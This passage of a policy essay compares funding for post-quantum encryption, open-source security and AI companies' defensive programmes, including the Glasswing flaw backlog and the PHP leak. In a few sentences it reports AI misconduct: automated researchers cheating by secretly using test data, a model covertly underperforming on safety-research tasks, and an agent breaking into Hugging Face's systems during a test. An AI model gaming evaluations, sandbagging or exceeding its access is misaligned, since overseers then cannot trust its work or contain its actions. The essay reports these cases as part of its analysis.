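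Congress may make the programme's future more secure. In June, lawmakers planned to write CISA's role into the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning that detailed rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). They may have a point, since Congress had to rewrite BioShield's payment rules after two years. But a law can guarantee a programme's existence and funding without prescribing how it should number flaws.

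### Encryption that resists quantum computers

Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them. Nobody has built such a computer, but messages that must stay secret for twenty years are already at risk, because spies can record them now and decrypt them once one exists.

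In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited the world's cryptographers to submit replacements for public-key algorithms vulnerable to quantum computers. It received 82 designs and accepted 69 for the first round. NIST published them all and asked everyone, including rival entrants, to try to break them. It had chosen earlier standards in much the same way, and it had a particular reason to work in the open because in 2014 it had withdrawn its recommendation of a random number generator that many experts believed the National Security Agency had deliberately weakened.

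Public attacks exposed flaws in two candidate designs in 2022. A researcher broke Rainbow, a finalist, with a weekend's computing on a laptop, and later that year two others broke SIKE, which was still under consideration, in about an hour. By then NIST had chosen four other designs, and in August 2024 it published standards based on three of them. AFCEA's *NIST Unveils Final Post-Quantum Encryption Standards* describes them as the result of an eight-year effort. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* publications page shows that the agency was still comparing further signature designs in May 2026, as possible backups or for special uses.

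The competition cost NIST little, because the entrants paid for their own research. They gained prestige and a chance to shape software that billions of people would use. In Clancy and colleagues' terms, it was a contest for the best entry, but without prize money.

Replacing the old encryption everywhere is a much bigger job, and it has gone fastest where a few companies could do it for everyone. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, switched on an early version of the new encryption for all its customers in 2022. Browser makers then added it to their updates, so most users changed over without knowing it. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reported in October that most of the traffic the company received from people used the new encryption. By April 2026 the share was over 65%, according to Cloudflare (2026). TechnologyChecker's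 *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which also counts automated traffic, put the share at 57% that quarter, up from 32% a year earlier.

These figures cover one company's traffic and only half of the problem. When a browser connects to a website, the two agree on a secret key, and the site proves its identity with a digital signature. The new encryption so far mostly protects the key. Protecting the key first is sensible because recorded messages are already at risk, while nobody can forge a signature until a quantum computer exists. The new signatures are also awkward to use because they are large. Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, lists one at 2,420 bytes, against 384 for a common older type. Cloudflare acknowledges that private networks linking a company's offices have also lagged behind the web.

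Federal agencies must use NIST's standards, and NIST's *Post-quantum cryptography* notes that many other governments often adopt them. GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* shows that Britain follows NIST, but South Korea has selected four designs of its own.

The official deadline has moved closer. A 2022 presidential memorandum set a 2035 target for federal systems, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. In June 2026 President Trump signed *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), an order that gives agencies until the end of 2030 to protect the keys in their most important systems and until the end of 2031 to replace the signatures. Agencies had to submit their plans by 22 October. A few days later, *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*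 (Dille, 2026) reported new guidance from NIST.

The order can be carried out only as far as Congress funds it, and in 2024 the White House estimated that the federal changeover would cost about $7.1 billion. Wiley's *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), a law firm's guide, points out that the order sets no deadline for power companies, banks and other private operators of critical infrastructure unless they are government contractors. The order also does not define which contractors it covers.

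On the same day, Trump signed a second order to speed up quantum computing, and the Department of Energy now hopes to deploy a quantum computer for scientific research by 2028. That machine may be far too small to break encryption, but recent progress in the field has already led Cloudflare to bring its deadline for full protection forward to 2029. If the government speeds up both quantum computers and the defences against them, the defences may not be ready any further ahead of the threat.

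### Why some support lasted

The encryption programme has outlasted three changes of president without a funding crisis. The table compares it with the other two cases.

| | US pandemic defence | Open-source security | Post-quantum encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders | One government | About a dozen companies for the 2014 fund, one US agency for CVE | One agency for the competition, then each user pays to switch |
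| Fixed deadline | Only for Warp Speed | None | 2030 and 2031 for key federal systems |
| Commercial demand | Weak outside a pandemic | Strong for the software, weak for its upkeep | Strong |
| Legal mandate | To prepare, but not to use any particular vaccine technology | None for the funds, proposed for CVE | Federal agencies must use the standards |
| Recent disaster | Anthrax in 2001, Covid in 2020 | Heartbleed in 2014, Log4j in 2021 | None |

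Commercial demand and legal mandate are the most plausible explanations, and they reinforce each other. A company that wants to sell software to federal agencies has to build in the new encryption, which its other customers then get too. Using it protects those customers' own secrets, so they don't need to wait for others to adopt it. By contrast, hardly anyone buys a vaccine against a virus that does not yet exist, and a company that repairs OpenSSL also repairs it for its competitors.

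Disasters seem to start programmes more readily than they sustain them. BioShield, Warp Speed, CEPI and the Core Infrastructure Initiative all began during or soon after a disaster. The encryption competition began with a mathematical result and a forecast that had received little news coverage, so it did not depend on attention that could fade.

Having many funders protects a programme against a sudden loss of funding, as happened with Moderna's bird flu vaccine, but not against a chronic shortage like CEPI's. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. A programme with one funder then has a 59% chance of keeping its money for five years. A programme with ten equal funders would also keep 59% of its money on average, but its chance of losing everything is only about one in 7,500. That chance is higher if governments all cut their budgets in the same recession.

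Deadlines probably help only when they are binding. The federal encryption deadlines specify what named agencies must replace and by when. The 100 Days Mission is not binding, and donors face no penalty if CEPI misses the target.

Three cases cannot show which of these differences mattered. The encryption programme had the strongest demand, the clearest mandate, the firmest deadlines and no disaster, and any one of the four could explain its survival. The table also leaves out other differences. The encryption competition was cheap, could end with a published document and had no politician campaigning against it, whereas pandemic defence costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year and has no end point. The expensive part of the encryption programme has just begun, and whoever becomes president in January 2029 could revoke the deadlines before they arrive.

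These are also well-known programmes whose outcomes were already known, so they have the same selection problem as the lists of abandoned technologies. The CVE catalogue may eventually provide a small test of one explanation. If Congress gives it a legal mandate and little else about it changes, its funding over the next ten years will give some evidence of what a mandate can do without commercial demand.

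## Funding and sharing AI for defence, 2023 to 2026

AI companies and governments have recently started several defensive programmes. Their results are not yet known, unlike those of BioShield. Three of the five programmes below mainly give free access to AI models, and the company that owns each model decides who gets access.

| Programme | Who pays | What recipients get | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
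| AI Resilience | OpenAI Foundation | Grants, the first worth more than $130 million in total | The Foundation |
| Rosalind Biodefense | OpenAI | Free use of a biology model | OpenAI |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | OpenAI | $1 billion of subsidised model access, training and technical help | OpenAI |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Use of an unreleased model, with up to $100 million of credits | Anthropic |
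| The Alignment Project | Governments, companies and charities | Grants of £50,000 to £1 million, computing power and advice | Reviewers for the UK AI Security Institute |

### What the programmes give

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged $1 billion in grants, as Beaty reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (2026). Only part of that is for defence. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba says the first AI Resilience grants total more than $130 million and cover engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. For pandemics, the Foundation favours protection that works against any germ, such as the indoor air cleaning that Buterin also recommends. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on aligning AI, and that the Foundation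 now considers this only part of the problem.

In May 2026, OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives vetted groups free access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists among the first users Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and CEPI, the vaccine coalition. CEPI may well work faster with the model, but free access does not reduce its $2.5 billion budget gap.

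OpenAI announced its much larger Daybreak commitment on 3 September 2026. Daybreak is a set of models and tools that find and fix security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the money is for organisations that defend essential services on small budgets, such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and volunteers who maintain open-source software. Applicants apply to OpenAI, which doesn't promise access or a timetable.

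Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let about 50 partners search their own software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. It later invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

The Alignment Project is the only one of the five with a broad group of funders. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, started it in July 2025 with over £15 million. The project's partners include Canadian and Australian government bodies, Anthropic, Amazon and several charities. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the total reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applicants competed for 60 grants. Companies help fund the project, but expert reviewers and a moderation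 board assessed the proposals.

This also comes closest of the five to coordinated intention, because its funders pool their money for an agreed purpose. The fund nearly doubled in seven months, as one would expect if early public commitments reassure later donors, although OpenAI and Microsoft may have had other reasons to join.

### Small sums beside the spending on AI

Chip sales give a rough idea of how much the world spends on AI. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter, about 93% of it from data centres, according to *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, November 2026). Its data-centre sales averaged about $49 million an hour. The Alignment Project, worth about $36 million, equals about 45 minutes of those sales. The first AI Resilience grants equal less than three hours, and the Daybreak commitment about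 20 hours.

The comparison is crude. Many of those chips run existing models for customers, and some run defensive tools. But chip sales don't include spending on buildings, electricity or researchers' salaries.

The Daybreak figure also overstates what OpenAI is giving up. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that the company is offering credits, access and training, not cash. If access with a list price of $1 cost OpenAI 40 cents to provide, a billion dollars of credits would cost it $400 million. OpenAI separately offers verified government bodies one version of Daybreak at half the commercial price. At the same assumed cost, it would still earn 10 cents per dollar of list price, so a discount can both subsidise buyers and promote the product.

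OpenAI's credits can only buy more AI, but a water utility may have a greater need for an engineer who can install the fixes.

### A head start for defenders

Under restricted access, a developer keeps a powerful model from the public but lets selected defenders use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have a model as capable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that other developers would soon have equally capable ones.

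The head start ends, at the latest, when someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model, which anybody can download, run and modify. Its developer can then no longer refuse customers or see how people use it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* on 16 October 2026, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well in cybersecurity as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested slightly older models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

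Defenders get all of this time only if they start using the restricted model immediately. If the developer takes two months to choose and train partners, a lead of six and a half months shrinks to four and a half.

Restricting access to a model can still matter when open-weight models are only a few months behind, because defenders can fix many flaws in that time. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* therefore goes too far in arguing that open-weight models are now so close that restricting access hardly matters. Suppose defenders know of 1,000 serious flaws and fix 100 a month. With a lead of six and a half months, they fix 650, leaving 350 for attackers with an open-weight model to find. With a lead of only four months, 600 remain. But if defenders can fix 200 a month, they finish in five months. Funders can therefore help either by protecting the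 lead or by speeding up repairs.

### Too many flaws and too few fixes

Glasswing's early results suggest that fixing flaws is harder than finding them. After a month, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Companies with their own engineers could act on reports of such flaws. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

Work on open-source software went much more slowly. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 projects, and by late May Mythos had flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which they had fixed 75. These were early figures, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but some had already asked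 Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

The backlog remained months later. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger when the project was almost five months old. Of 26,153 findings, Anthropic had reported 2,096 that maintainers had not yet fixed, and the ledger listed 202 as fixed. At that rate, about 40 fixes a month, maintainers would need more than four years to clear the reports they already had. Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421 fixes, which would cut the time to about two years, still far longer than the head start lasts.

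Many of the reports may not need urgent attention. Among the flaws with ratings from both Claude and the maintainers in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic had also withdrawn 245 findings, more than the ledger listed as fixed. A single false alarm can easily take up all the time of a volunteer who has two free hours a week.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier goes further and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He objects that Anthropic asks people to trust its figures while refusing to release the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, because they would help attackers until users have installed the patches. But without them, outsiders cannot check how much restricted access adds. UK AISI's tests give some support to Anthropic's view, since Mythos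 was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

Anthropic has put much more money into finding flaws than into fixing them. It offered up to $100 million of credits for its models and about $4 million for open-source security, according to Value The Markets' *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. Once volunteer maintainers have more reports than they can handle, giving them another million dollars would probably prevent more attacks than spending it on searching. AI can also draft and test fixes, but someone who knows the software still has to approve them, and users still have to install them.

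In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Mythos found more flaws in weeks than maintainers could fix in years, and the resulting backlog fits their argument well.

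### The PHP leak

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024, but the bugs went unfixed because nobody could turn them into an attack. In August 2026, during an audit that OpenAI had paid for, the security firm Calif found a way to take over servers running PHP, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's security firm Wiz found the flaws independently a few weeks later.

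A small group then kept the flaws secret for about ten weeks while programmers prepared a fix that changed some 200 files. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the secret began to leak on 20 October, when the flaws' catalogue numbers appeared on internet forums. Calif then published a video of its own attack by mistake. The next morning another company, Chainguard, released software containing the fix before PHP had announced it.

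PHP rushed out its patches that day. The European Union's and Britain's cybersecurity agencies had advised organisations to take systems offline before the patches were ready, as Constantin reported in *PHP2Shell* (2026). Several security companies also saw attempted attacks before the release, according to *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026). The feared mass break-ins did not happen, and by December Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted. It is hard to tell, because the outcome would have been the same whether the emergency response prevented the break-ins or was unnecessary.

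In *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, Krazit (2026) says the process was in some ways a model of cooperation between researchers and AI companies, but broke down at the last moment. The breakdown was a typical case of the unilateralist's curse, though at least one of the leaks was accidental.

Calif says that it used only models available to any customer and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. If so, restricted access gave defenders no advantage in this case. They were ahead because they looked first, and Wiz's discovery shows that an attacker might have been only weeks behind.

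Publishing a repair reveals even a the flaw that had been kept secret, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox repairs into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the corrected code but had not yet sent the update to users. So defenders with a six-month lead in models can have less than six months to deal with a flaw. Their head start ends when someone leaks the flaw, finds it independently or publishes the repair, and users then need to update within days.

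### Promises that lapsed

OpenAI made the best-known promise of lasting support for protective AI research in July 2023. It created a team to work out how to control superintelligent AI and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Because this was a fixed amount, it would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more computing power. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of its current supply is only 0.7% of what it will have in three years.

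OpenAI did not keep even this limited promise. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and never came close to providing the full 20%. The company moved some of the researchers elsewhere and continued to study alignment, but without the protected budget.

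The promise had no contract behind it, so nobody could sue OpenAI on behalf of alignment research the way a vaccine maker can sue a government that breaks a purchase contract. OpenAI also published no accounts that would have let outsiders check whether it was keeping the promise. The team was competing for the same chips as colleagues building products.

Joint funding has not made the Alignment Project permanent either. In February 2026 the UK government promised, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a second round of grants that summer. UK AISI now says on the programme's page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Researchers who spent the spring preparing applications have reason not to rely on such announcements. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

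OpenAI wants recipients to use the whole $1 billion in Daybreak credits within six months, or by about March 2027. When the credits run out, attacks will continue, and a water company that has come to rely on the tools will need a new subsidy or room in its own budget to keep using them.

### The Paris Call

Most of these programmes depend on one company's decisions. On 9 November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an attempt to get governments and companies to agree on common practices.

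The Paris declaration's list of signatories grew within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. It also adds verification to the list of urgent priorities.

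*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. No Chinese company is on either list. The Call therefore leaves out the two leading AI powers and the makers of the strongest open-weight models, whose release dates largely determine how long defenders stay ahead.

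Signatories to the declaration agree to build a common framework for testing advanced models, publish results that are not sensitive, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers commit to having ways to shut their models down, including during training. But they have to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will only explore whether a new mechanism for reporting incidents would help. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. It sets no deadlines and no shared limits on risk.

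The signatories have publicly stated a common goal but have not yet coordinated their plans. The Montreal Protocol made it costly to stay outside, but Google and Meta lose nothing by not signing. A company that suspects its rivals will ignore the Call has little reason to do more than the text requires.

Whether a company signed the Call is also a poor guide to whether it will cooperate. Google did not sign, but its Wiz researchers worked on the PHP flaws with OpenAI and Calif before the Call existed. That group had a specific problem, a shared deadline and an obvious danger to everyone if it failed, and these probably did more to bring rivals together than a declaration would have.

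### Does AI labour make research easier to redirect?

Redirecting human scientists is expensive because they have spent years learning one subject. An AI system can switch topics as soon as it gets new instructions, so a funder might be able to move effort into protective research far more cheaply by using AI.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known faults in AI models, such as deception, revealing private information and flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing ways to retrain a small model, running the experiments and sharing their results. A separate program scored each method on tests whose questions the copies could not see, and rejected any method that damaged the model's general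 abilities.

The best method reduced all ten faults and also worked on a test not used in the search. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, giving each person up to eight hours. The AI researchers found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour each, while the people were paid $150 an hour. Five AI researchers working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $128, plus the cost of renting chips to train the models, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's idea.

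Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the AI researchers tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best, which also made it more likely that a good result was partly luck. In three of the seven cases, no human idea both improved the score and preserved the model's abilities, so the AI researchers had little to beat. They also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for instance by secretly using test data. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, which sells the model. Still, the same setup worked on ten different faults, and funders want that flexibility.

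AI seems to make it cheaper to redirect research towards protection where people have already defined the problem and built a good test. Much protective research doesn't meet those conditions. Nobody can yet measure whether a superintelligent AI is safe, and a vaccine still needs trials in people. The expensive human work shifts to building the tests and checking the results.

Cheap AI labour speeds up dangerous research too, so protective technology gains an advantage only if AI is better at protective work or funders buy more of it. Some evidence suggests that a model can be worse at protective work. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research, and did not disclose that it was doing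 worse work.

### Public good or chosen remedy?

Through their programmes, companies may be supplying a public good that governments have neglected. Water utilities and volunteer programmers cannot pay much for security, yet millions of people depend on them. OpenAI and Anthropic have tools that would help and can provide them for less than anyone else. Barrett's work on public goods suggests that one party will sometimes pay for everyone if it gains enough itself. An AI company gains a good deal by avoiding a reputation for helping criminals. Anthropic also gave up sales by keeping Mythos off the market.

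The less flattering reading is that firms are choosing the remedies for risks they help to create. OpenAI announced the Daybreak commitment on the day it released GPT-6 Astra, which it rates Critical for cyber risk, the highest category in its own safety framework. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) notes that one of OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test in July. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. These circumstances gave it reason to prefer remedies that use its products and improve its reputation over ones that delay its next release. In August, however, it said it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

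Both readings can be true of the same programme. Suppose that releasing a model causes $5 billion of expected damage to people who never used it, and that the company spends $1 billion on a programme that prevents $3 billion of this damage. The programme is excellent value, but those people are still $2 billion worse off than if the company had not released the model. However, if a rival would otherwise have released an equally dangerous model at the same time, those people would have faced the same damage anyway, and the programme saves them $3 billion. Companies in a race tend to believe that their rivals would do this, and outsiders can rarely check whether they are right.

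Who picks the remedies matters more than what the companies intend. OpenAI is unlikely to fund a study of whether it should release models more slowly, and a utility that depends on free credits may hesitate to ask for one. OpenAI pays about a fifth of the Alignment Project's cost but does not choose the winners alone. Companies could support cyberdefence in the same way, by paying into a fund whose independent managers are free to spend the money on maintainers' wages, a competitor's model or defences that don't use AI.
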